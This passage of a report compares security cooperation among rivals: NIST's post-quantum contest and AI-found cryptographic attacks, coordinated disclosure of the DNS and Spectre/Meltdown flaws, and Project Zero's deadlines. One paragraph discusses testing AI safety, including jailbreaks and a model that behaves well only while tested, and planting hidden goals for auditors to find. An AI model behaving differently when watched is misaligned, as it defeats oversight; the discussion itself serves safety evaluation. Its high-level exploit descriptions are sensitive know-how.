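Kyber's designers made their method free to use, as the rules required, but two older patents held by others covered similar ideas. One, for an invention by Carlos Aguilar Melchor and Philippe Gaborit, belonged to the French research agency CNRS and the University of Limoges. The other came from Ding, the co-inventor of Rainbow. Experts disagreed about whether either patent covered Kyber, and companies would not want to settle the question in court after building Kyber into millions of devices.

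When NIST selected Kyber in July 2022, it was still negotiating patent licences. It said it might switch to NTRU, a similar finalist without the patent problem, if it had no agreements by the end of the year. That November it published the terms of both licences, which let anyone use the patents free of charge to implement the standard.

The timing probably helped. A patent owner can ask for far more once the whole internet has adopted a method, but in 2022 a patent on Kyber would have been worth little if NIST had chosen NTRU. The owners therefore gave up a smaller advantage, A in the first section's inequality, than they would have a few years later. A standards body that had already published its standard, or had no second choice, would have had much less bargaining power.

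The licences cover only the algorithm as NIST standardised it, so a company that modifies Kyber may lose their protection, much as a rival who altered DES lost the protection of its design. The entrants' own promises can also lapse. The statement that Serge Fehr of the HAWK team signed for NIST (2023) lets submitters take back the rights they granted if their scheme leaves the contest.

### Bernstein's objections

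Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, argues in *Cryptographic Competitions* (2020) that contests reduce security risks less than people assume. He has a stake because he helped design a winning entry, SPHINCS+, and a losing one, NTRU Prime.

His first objection is that there are too few expert attackers for so many designs. The 69 accepted submissions competed for the time of the same small community, and a researcher who wants a publication may prefer an easy target to an important one. NIST responds by narrowing the field in rounds, as it did for AES. That helps, but NIST still has to ask for attacks. In December 2025, NIST mathematician Liu (2025) posted a reminder on the contest's public forum encouraging people to attack the second-round signature schemes and look for errors in their specifications and proofs.

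Bernstein's second objection is that designers have a reason to trim their safety margins until a design looks fast, because anyone can measure speed but nobody can directly measure security. In its 2001 report, for example, NIST treated table lookups, which make AES fast in software, as safe from attackers who time the computer. In 2005 Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by timing its responses. NIST can reply that it also chose SPHINCS+, which is slow and has large signatures, because its security depends on very few assumptions. It also preferred HQC to BIKE, a rival with smaller keys, because it had more confidence in the analysis of HQC. Still, Rainbow's nested layers and the repeating patterns in structured lattices support Bernstein's objection, since both exist for efficiency and both gave attackers extra structure to work with.

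His third complaint is that NIST selects winners opaquely. He sued the agency for records of the process, including its dealings with NSA, and in 2023 he argued that NIST had overestimated the security of the smallest version of Kyber by multiplying two numbers that it should have added. Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, told New Scientist that NIST disagreed with the analysis and that the question had no scientifically certain answer. NIST also points to the long reports in which it explains each round's choices, and says it made the decisions itself. DES users never got that much explanation. But the reports come after the decisions, and an entrant cannot tell from the call for proposals how NIST will weigh speed against security.

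### What AI has broken, and what it has not

HAWK reached the third round in May 2026 after about two years of public review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a serious weakness with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The weakness is a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that speeds up the search for the secret key. For HAWK-256, a deliberately small version that the designers offered as a target, the expected number of operations in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

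The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break, but the attack halved their effective key strength, and the team would have had to double the key size to restore it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), points out that efficiency was the whole reason for HAWK, and that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. His second point resembles Jao's remark about SIKE, and it suggests that AI could find other attacks that people have overlooked.

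Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its result in June and published it in late July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the public post, and the HAWK team withdrew about 17 hours after the post. Similar tools are speeding up other contests. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NGCC Round 1* that researchers posted 104 findings in three days when China opened its own post-quantum competition in September. An AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second.

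The news about the finished standards is different. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal model, for certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work two weeks early, gives its running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components, k, stays fixed. The result was important because this running time grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

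This doesn't mean that anyone can break ML-KEM, where n is 256. Taken at face value, 256 to the power log₂ 256 is only 2⁶⁴, but the O notation leaves out a multiplier in the exponent, and a multiplier of 16 would give 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest ML-KEM, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The stronger versions of ML-KEM also increase k and keep n the same, so the speed-up in n doesn't directly apply. NIST (2026) has assessed the work and remains confident in its standards.

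Bernstein had anticipated this kind of problem. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), posted on the cr.yp.to blog in June, he disputed a defence of using ML-KEM without an older method alongside it. The defence relied partly on the absence of any known attack that exploited the structure at ML-KEM's actual sizes. There is still no such attack, but that is less reassuring now that an algorithm exploits the structure at enormous sizes. CIRG expects improvements, and recommends combining methods from different branches of mathematics and standardising a wider range of them, even if this means some loss of efficiency.

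Theorists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, to argue that exact versions of some lattice problems are also exponentially hard. These arguments lost their support when OpenAI used AI to refute the hypothesis in October 2026. ML-KEM's designers had not relied on those arguments, because they chose key sizes based on how much computation the best known attacks require. The refutation has also led to classical attacks on structured lattices whose running time, CIRG notes, grows slightly more slowly than an exponential.

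| Method | What happened | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, SIKE | Researchers recovered secret keys in 2022 | Out of the contest |
| HAWK | An AI-found attack halved its key strength | Withdrawn |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | A quantum algorithm improved on earlier attacks only at enormous sizes | Unbroken |
| Exact lattice problems | A hardness argument lost its assumption | No direct effect on key sizes |
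| Some older cryptography | AI developers found weaknesses and withheld the details | Faster replacement |

The last row may matter most to ordinary users. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), one cryptographer inferred from NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves are vulnerable, while the security firm Bitsight read the same advice as just a checklist. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that NIST is considering whether to retire older methods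 sooner.

This resembles IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis, with the large difference that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that a problem exists and said what to replace. A bank can act on that, but a cryptographer designing something new learns very little from it.

### Attacks that anyone can check

An open competition needs a specification precise enough that everyone attacks the same scheme. It also needs attacks that anyone can check, or the organiser has to decide whom to believe. HAWK met both conditions, because its designers had published exactly how it worked and anyone who doubted the attack could run Anthropic's code to see whether it recovered a key.

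Checking an attack is slow when nobody can run it. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a version of AES cut from ten rounds to seven. It found the attack in a week, but running it would take 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is not feasible. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the analysis. A machine-checked proof can sometimes help. According to Keyfactor, a researcher named Simon published a claim in July 2026 that would have undermined the security of the lattice standards against quantum computers, and others refuted it with such a proof in about two weeks.

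An alignment method would meet the first condition only in part. A developer could write down its training procedure, but few outsiders could afford to repeat it. Specifying what the developer promises would be harder. A cipher's designer can promise that recovering a key takes at least 2¹²⁸ operations, but an attacker couldn't tell from "the model pursues the goals its developers intend" what would count as a break.

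Narrower promises are easier to test. If a developer promises that its model will never reveal a certain password, anyone with access to the model can check a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block) by entering it and seeing whether the password comes out. A contest is much less suitable for detecting a model that behaves well whenever people test it and pursues some other goal when they don't, because an attacker may have no input that demonstrates the problem. An organiser could address this by secretly training a goal into a model and asking teams to find or remove it. The organiser would then know the right answer, but a planted goal might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

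Cryptographers can also learn a lot from small targets such as HAWK-256, because they can usually calculate how an attack would scale to the full-size versions. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting how a result from a small AI model would carry over to a frontier one. SIKE's fatal flaw also went unnoticed for 11 years, whereas AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

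## Flaws that hit every vendor at once: DNS in 2008, Spectre and Meltdown in 2018

A cryptographer who breaks a candidate cipher can publish the attack immediately, because nobody relies on the cipher yet. Publishing a flaw in a product that people already use is riskier. Publishing before a fix exists shows criminals how to exploit the flaw, but staying silent leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the software industry's compromise, and it works fairly smoothly when one company makes the product. When dozens of competitors have the same flaw, they all have to learn about it, keep it secret, and finish their fixes at about the same time.

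### From the Morris worm to disclosure guidelines

In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, spread across the early internet. It infected about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). Two officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped engineers check their fixes and share them over the network, then proposed a permanent team to do this work. DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University less than two weeks after the attack, according to Communications of the ACM. The team is now called the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC.

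CERT/CC became a go-between, passing vulnerability reports from finders to vendors. In the 1990s many researchers lost patience with private reporting because vendors could ignore a report indefinitely. Some turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw, often including a working attack, without waiting for a fix. According to the disclosure guide from the Software Engineering Institute (2017), CERT/CC's parent organisation, their reasons were that customers can protect themselves and demand action from the vendor, and that other researchers can check the finding. Some vendors would rather tell nobody, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. It is hard to say how well secrecy works, since the flaws stay hidden.

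Most researchers now accept coordinated disclosure as a compromise. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) cites an internet survey of about 400 researchers, in which some 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% practised full disclosure. The guidelines were published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

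The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company. Both are written mainly for cases with one finder and one vendor. A working group convened by a US Commerce Department agency, NTIA (2015), found no broad consensus on what to do when a flaw affects several vendors. FIRST's guidelines grew out of that effort but did not settle the matter. Manion (2018), who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that disclosure to one vendor was largely solved but disclosure to many was still unsolved.

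### The steps when many vendors share a flaw

A finder first reports the flaw to a vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, ideally with a short program that demonstrates it. The recipient normally acknowledges the report within a day or two and checks that the attack works.

Somebody then has to find out which other products have the flaw. If they all contain the same faulty component, its maker can write one fix for everyone else to install. If many companies have made the same mistake independently, each has to write its own. The Software Engineering Institute describes a case in which CERT/CC found one error in more than 23,000 Android apps and had to contact thousands of developers. (Some jailbreaks likewise work on several companies' AI models.)

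Next the parties agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the vendors write and test their fixes. Embargoes commonly last 45 to 90 days. Keeping everyone informed gets harder quickly as the group grows, because 10 vendors form 45 pairs and 80 vendors form 3,160. CERT/CC has therefore usually talked to each vendor separately. This helps protect the secret, but CERT/CC has to keep track of who knows what and can become a bottleneck.

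When the embargo ends, the vendors try to release their fixes on the same day, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of one company's program, see what changed, and look for the same weakness in a competitor's. They also publish an explanation, since system administrators often put off installing an update unless they know what it is for. If somebody leaks the flaw or starts exploiting it, the parties usually publish early with whatever fixes they have.

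### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. When someone types a bank's web address, their computer requests the numerical address of the bank's machine from a nearby name server. If that name server doesn't have the address, it gets it from the bank's own name server and stores it for later.

A name server accepts an answer only if it carries the same identification number as the question. In 2008 that number was often the only thing an attacker had to guess, and it had just 65,536 possible values. The attacker could ask the name server for a bank's address, then immediately flood it with false answers, hoping that one with the right number would arrive before the real answer. If the real answer arrived first, the name server stored it, and the attacker had to wait for it to expire, often for hours, before trying again.

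Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the name server about names that don't exist, such as 1.bank.com and 2.bank.com. The name server has no stored answer for these names, so each question starts a new race. Each false answer also includes an address for www.bank.com. If the attacker wins just one race, the name server stores that address because it seems to come from the bank, and everyone who uses that name server and types the bank's address then goes to the attacker's machine.

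If 100 false answers can arrive before the real one, the attacker's chance of winning a race is about 1 in 655, and a fast connection allows hundreds of races in a short time. Kaminsky said an attack could succeed in ten seconds. According to Duo Security's *The Great DNS Vulnerability of 2008 by Dan Kaminsky*, he found the attack worked on every name server except one written by Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who later criticised NIST's competitions.

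Since 1999, Bernstein's program had sent each question from a randomly chosen port, a number that tells a computer which program should receive the reply. An attacker had to guess both the port and the identification number, from up to 4.3 billion combinations. In the example above, this cuts the chance of winning a race to about 1 in 43 million. FIRST notes that people had stressed the importance of this defence on public mailing lists, yet many other DNS programs still lacked it in 2008. Those programs had gone without a free defence for nine years, probably because adding it did not seem urgent until someone had a practical attack.

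Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, who had written widely used DNS software, and Vixie told him never to mention the flaw on a mobile phone again. On 31 March 2008, Vixie gathered 16 experts and engineers from companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Sun at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington. Some flew in from as far away as Finland, and many did not know what the meeting was about until Kaminsky explained, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*.

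The group agreed to use random ports and release the fixes on the same day. Claburn (2008) reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* that Kaminsky and more than 80 vendors announced the flaw and the fixes together on 8 July. Random ports protect against forged answers in general, so the update helped to keep the trick with non-existent names secret from attackers who examined it. Kaminsky planned to explain the trick on 6 August at the Black Hat security conference, which would have given administrators about four weeks to install the fix.

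The details of the DNS flaw stayed secret for 13 days after the patches were released. On 21 July the German researcher Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake, published a largely correct guess. The security firm Matasano, which already knew the details, then accidentally posted an explanation that confirmed it. The firm soon removed the post, but others had copied it, and working attack programs appeared within days.

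The leak did much less harm than it would have in April, because the fixes were already available. At the conference, Kaminsky said that most of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had protected their machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008). That is encouraging, but it does not cover small internet providers. The fix also slowed the attack but did not make it impossible.

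### Spectre and Meltdown

To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will need next and starts on it early, sometimes before checking that the program has permission. If the prediction was wrong or the program lacked permission, the processor discards the result. The discarded work still leaves a trace in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory.

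In the Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte it isn't allowed to, such as one character of a password. Before the processor blocks the read, it fetches the byte and runs the attacker's next instruction, which uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 places in memory to load. The processor then discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte. Repeating this copies out protected memory piece by piece. In the subtler Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to guess wrongly while it runs somebody else's program, so that the victim's own code leaves the trace in the cache.

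Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected those of Intel, AMD and Arm. Cloud companies faced the greatest risk because their customers share machines, and one customer might read another's data. No single company could solve the problem, because most of the defences needed changes both to the processor's built-in instructions and to operating systems such as Windows and Linux. Fully fixing most of the flaws required new chips.

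Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, told the chip makers about the flaws in June 2017. The team normally published after 90 days, but this time the parties agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. The secret came out early, partly because Linux developers work in public. From November, outsiders could see them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down, and the developers gave little explanation for it. The technology news site The Register worked out much of the story on 2 January, and Google published the details the next day.

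| Who | When they learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 2017 |
| Companies that design their own processors to Arm's specifications | Within 10 days of Arm |
| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December 2017 |
| Companies that manufacture Arm's ready-made designs | January 2018 |
| US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team | 3 January 2018, from Intel |
| CERT/CC | 3 January 2018, from the public websites |

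Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, gave a reason for Arm's own choices about whom to tell: companies with their own designs had to investigate them, while those using Arm's designs could wait for Arm's fix. Telling FreeBSD so late is harder to justify, because it had to write its own fix. When the news broke, FreeBSD couldn't estimate when that fix would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor of Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, told its customers that Intel's strict embargo had limited its understanding of the danger.

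Many of the fixes were faulty. Intel's update made machines unstable, and a Microsoft update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting. Microsoft's first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion attributes such problems to technical complexity and, in some cases, to lack of time. Complexity probably mattered more at Intel and Microsoft, which had known about the flaws for months.

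### The Senate hearing

Committees in both houses of Congress wrote to the companies to ask whom they had told, and the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July 2018, at which Intel declined to testify. The committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that Intel had told Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government. Senators worried that a foreign government could have used the flaws for spying before anyone fixed them.

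Intel had told lawmakers that it saw no need to inform the government because hackers had not exploited the flaws (Reuters, 2018). This is a weak reason, because Kim told the hearing that Arm could not detect whether anybody had exploited them, and the best time to warn defenders is before attacks begin. Intel also argued that it had followed disclosure guidelines that US-CERT supported, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. That is a better defence, since the guidelines give priority to the companies that can write a fix.

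Companies also have good reasons to hesitate before telling a government. Some agencies attack computers as well as defending them, and a company that sells worldwide would have to decide which governments to trust. Manion proposed judging governments by whether they would keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. Notice also has to come early enough to be useful. Microsoft had a programme that told qualified governments about flaws five days before publication. Under the original plan, it would have told them on 4 January, but the flaws became public on 3 January.

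Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to require suppliers to notify the government, while Thune preferred to avoid a new law. Arm changed its practice anyway. When researchers found another variant later in 2018, the company briefed the US Department of Homeland Security before publication and gave the affected manufacturers about a month's notice.

### Why rivals kept the secret

A DNS vendor that released its fix in April 2008 would have protected its customers three months sooner. It would also have drawn attackers' attention to everyone else's name servers, including some that its customers used when they connected through a hotel or another company. Processor makers had even less to gain from acting alone, because their fixes depended on the operating systems.

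Companies gave up little advantage by sharing (A in the first section's inequality), because warning a competitor about a flaw they both have does not teach it how to build a better product. The sharer would also lose a lot from a rival's failure (L) if customers stopped trusting name servers or cloud computing in general.

A competitor without the flaw has less reason to cooperate. AMD's processors were not vulnerable to Meltdown, so the Linux fix would have slowed them down without making them safer. On 26 December 2017 an AMD engineer publicly asked the Linux developers to exempt them, explaining that they did not allow the kind of early access the fix was meant to block. The request was reasonable, but it gave outsiders a strong clue to the undisclosed flaw.

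Each vendor also fears being the last one without a fix. After the flaw is published, attackers know what to look for, and the slowest vendor's customers are the easiest targets. That vendor wants a long embargo, while the fastest wants to protect its customers immediately. The NTIA working group found that fast vendors tend to wait for slow ones because they fear being left out of the next embargo.

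The Software Engineering Institute compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing early is worth $3 million to a vendor and that exclusion costs it $1 million in every later case. The vendor should keep the embargo if it expects more than three later cases. The threat of exclusion supplies the extra incentive missing from Gordon and colleagues' model of security sharing, in which firms free to choose how much to share ended up sharing nothing.

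The threat doesn't work on everyone. OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, has a policy of not waiting for embargoes to end. In 2017 it quietly fixed a Wi-Fi flaw called KRACK before the agreed date, with the reluctant consent of Mathy Vanhoef, who had found the flaw. Vanhoef said afterwards that he would give OpenBSD less advance notice in future, so its users may get later fixes for other flaws he finds.

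### Who gets in

Excluding a vendor from early notice works as a punishment because early notice is a commercial advantage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had months to prepare their clouds for Meltdown and Spectre, while smaller competitors had to start when the news broke. Google had the best position, since it employed some of the finders, made an operating system and ran a cloud business. This advantage can arise without collusion, because coordinators can protect the most users by telling the biggest companies first. But customers who notice that the big clouds were ready have another reason to leave a small one. FIRST also lists deliberate withholding for competitive advantage among the causes of poor communication between competing vendors.

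The usual defence is that every additional party might leak. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 10% with 10 parties and 55% with 80. CERT/CC's record suggests that 1% may be too high for most cases. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, and of none by the US government's own response teams. But few of those cases were as tempting to talk about as Meltdown.

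The size of the group doesn't explain either leak very well. More than 80 DNS vendors took part, and they kept the secret until the fixes were out. Leaving out DigitalOcean didn't stop outsiders from working out Meltdown from changes that Linux developers had to make in public. The length of the embargo probably mattered more. Manion thought such an important secret was unlikely to last so long, and advised shorter embargoes when more parties are involved.

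A long embargo also gives other people time to find the flaw. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. The Software Engineering Institute cites one study in which 2% of the flaws in Google's Chrome browser had several independent finders, and another that put the rate for Android flaws at 22% a year. At 20% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within seven months would be about 12%. The NTIA working group considered a silent leak, in which attackers know about the flaw while vendors believe it is still secret, worse than a public leak.

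Manion told the Senate that the vendors had been reasonably successful overall but had put too much weight on preventing early publication. He suggested telling people in stages, starting with those who can write the original fix, then the companies that build on their products, and finally, in rare cases, major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Late notice limits the risk because each new party has less time to leak. If the 1% chance applies to a six-month embargo and builds up evenly, telling 50 more companies at the start would add about a 39% chance of a leak. Telling them two weeks before the end would add only about 4%, and most of the fixes should be ready by then. Two weeks is enough for a small cloud company to schedule repairs and warn its customers, but FreeBSD, which had to write its own fix, would have needed much longer.

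## Google Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

In the DNS and Meltdown cases, the finders and vendors agreed on how long to keep the flaws secret. Project Zero, the Google team that told the chip makers about Meltdown, normally sets the deadline itself. Google announced the team in July 2014 and gave it the job of looking for flaws in any widely used software. In the founding post, Evans (2014), who recruited the team, promised vendors a "reasonable time" to get fixes to users. The team settled on 90 days, after which it publishes the details whether or not a fix exists.

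According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and in that time many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

### What Google gains

Google depends on other companies' software. People use its search engine and its Chrome browser on Windows PCs and iPhones, and in 2009 hackers broke into Google through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google's loss from a rival's accident, L in the first section's inequality, is therefore large. Project Zero also attracts skilled researchers, who get to publish their work.

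Google may also gain in a less admirable way, since publishing a flaw in a competitor's product can make that product look unsafe. Two of the team's practices limit this advantage. Google's other departments normally get no early access to reports about outside software, and the team applies its deadline to Google's own products. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's Android system and Pixel phones. Two of the five had been pending since 17 March.

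### Quarrels with Microsoft and Apple

On 11 January 2015 the team enforced the deadline by publishing a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called this a "gotcha" that might hurt customers. Later that month the team published three flaws in Apple's Mac software.

Betz had a good point, because waiting two more days would have done users very little harm. In February the team added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a fix, and stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends and holidays, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. But a deadline that moves whenever a vendor asks would put little pressure on anyone. By July 2025 the team had granted longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases,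 including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

The team has since changed the rule several times. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early. In 2021 it began publishing 30 days after a fix that met the deadline, to give users time to install it (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*).

In July 2025 the team started publicly naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) explained that when one company fixes a component, the companies that build that component into their products often go a long time without the fix. A phone maker that knows a report exists can ask its chip supplier about it. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) said he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

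The largest change came on 13 November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish each vulnerability a fixed number of days after reporting it, with no grace period and no extra time for installing fixes. The deadline is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

| When the vendor releases a fix | Published under the 2021 rule | Published under the 90-day rule of 2026 | Published under the 30-day rule of 2028 |
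|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 30, 50 days before the fix |
| Day 100, with a grace period under the old rule | Day 120 | Day 90, 10 days before the fix | Day 30, 70 days before the fix |

### Does the pressure work?

The best-known statistical evidence on whether disclosure speeds up patching comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to estimate the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one at any given moment. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, an increase to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

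Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. The results held in a second data set. But publication was not random. Finders who published because a vendor was slow would make the effect look smaller than it was, while leaks just before a planned patch would make it look larger. The study also measures the effect of publication, whereas Project Zero relies mostly on the threat of publication.

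Project Zero reports that it applied a 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws up to July 2025 and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. The rate since the grace period began in February 2015 is 96.9%.

Most of that improvement comes from the grace period. Subtracting the later cases from the total leaves 204 early ones, of which 35, or 17%, had no patch when the team published. Among the 1,927 later cases, vendors fixed 238 during the grace period and failed to fix 60 in time, so about 15% still took longer than 90 days, only slightly below the earlier 17%. The deadline may have sped up vendors when it was introduced, but the figures show little further progress in meeting it.

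The team has some before-and-after evidence. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this was due to the deadline, since security was becoming more important to these companies anyway. Some vendors also moved Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

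The harm to users is harder to measure, and nobody has a full count of the users whom attackers harmed between a flaw's publication and its fix. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because a practical attack usually needs several flaws and a lot of extra work, and anyone able to do that work could find another way in. This is plausible for the phones and browsers it often studies, but the argument is weaker for a flaw that is useful by itself.

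Other research is less favourable to early publication. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies act faster, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Their sample left out flaws that nobody exploited, so it cannot show how often publication was harmless. The findings suggest that publishing attack code is a poor way to get a fix, even if threatening to publish a report works well.

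### Bug bounties and silence

Someone who finds a flaw can threaten to publish it only if no contract forbids it. Many companies now run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started one in 1995, and firms such as HackerOne later began running them for other companies. Bounties give researchers a legal way to earn money from flaws they might otherwise sell to attackers or never look for.

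The payment often comes with conditions. A company may forbid the finder to publish without its permission, and some invitation-only programmes forbid participants even to mention that the programme exists. If the company never gives permission, the last step of coordinated disclosure, publication, doesn't happen, and competitors with the same weakness don't hear about it.

In 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that a website could switch on a Mac user's camera through the video-calling program Zoom. He turned down a bounty because its terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a fix. When he published after 90 days, Zoom first defended its design, then changed it within about a day. The case supports the use of deadlines, but it also shows how a bounty's terms could keep a flaw from the public, because a researcher who needed the money might have accepted them.

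Uber misused its bounty programme more seriously. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. An ordinary bounty doesn't cover data theft, but using the programme made the payment look routine. The public learned of the theft only a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, for his part in the cover-up.

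Confidentiality is hard to justify after users have installed the fix, when it mainly protects the company's reputation.

### Project Glasswing

Bounties and deadlines developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks or months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model later used against HAWK, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the time.

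Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing useful about its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and check that the company had that exact text in April. This lets a finder prove priority without publishing early.

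Through Glasswing, Anthropic shared a tool for finding flaws, as well as the flaws themselves, with companies that compete with it in AI. It probably gave up little competitive advantage, because the partners could use the model without learning how to build it. The partners got a head start on everyone outside the programme, much as the large cloud companies did with Meltdown.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

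Finding flaws faster does not make anyone better at fixing them. Silvanovich writes that her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The team's November list had 44 open reports. Of these, 33 were about Apple's software, including nine that the team had sent on a single day.

A small open-source project has far fewer people than Apple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 20 valid reports a week and can fix six, in the order they arrive. The queue grows by 14 a week. Reports that arrive after about five and a half weeks will miss a 90-day deadline, and those that arrive after a little less than two weeks will miss a 30-day one. At that point the maintainers cannot meet the deadline by trying harder, so attackers learn about the unfixed bugs from publication and the fixes come no sooner.

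Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a project many findings, and to including a suggested fix where possible. A slower pace is easier for maintainers, but the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report, so a flaw it has found but not yet reported can stay secret for much longer than the official limit.

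Waiting is also riskier than it used to be, because another AI model may find the same flaw, which Anthropic reports is becoming more common. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. After a patch, it will normally wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. Silvanovich considers this kind of delay nearly worthless, because AI can help attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The 30-day wait might still stop less capable attackers.

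### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of most websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that, under the right conditions, an attacker without a password could use the flaws to run programs on a server.

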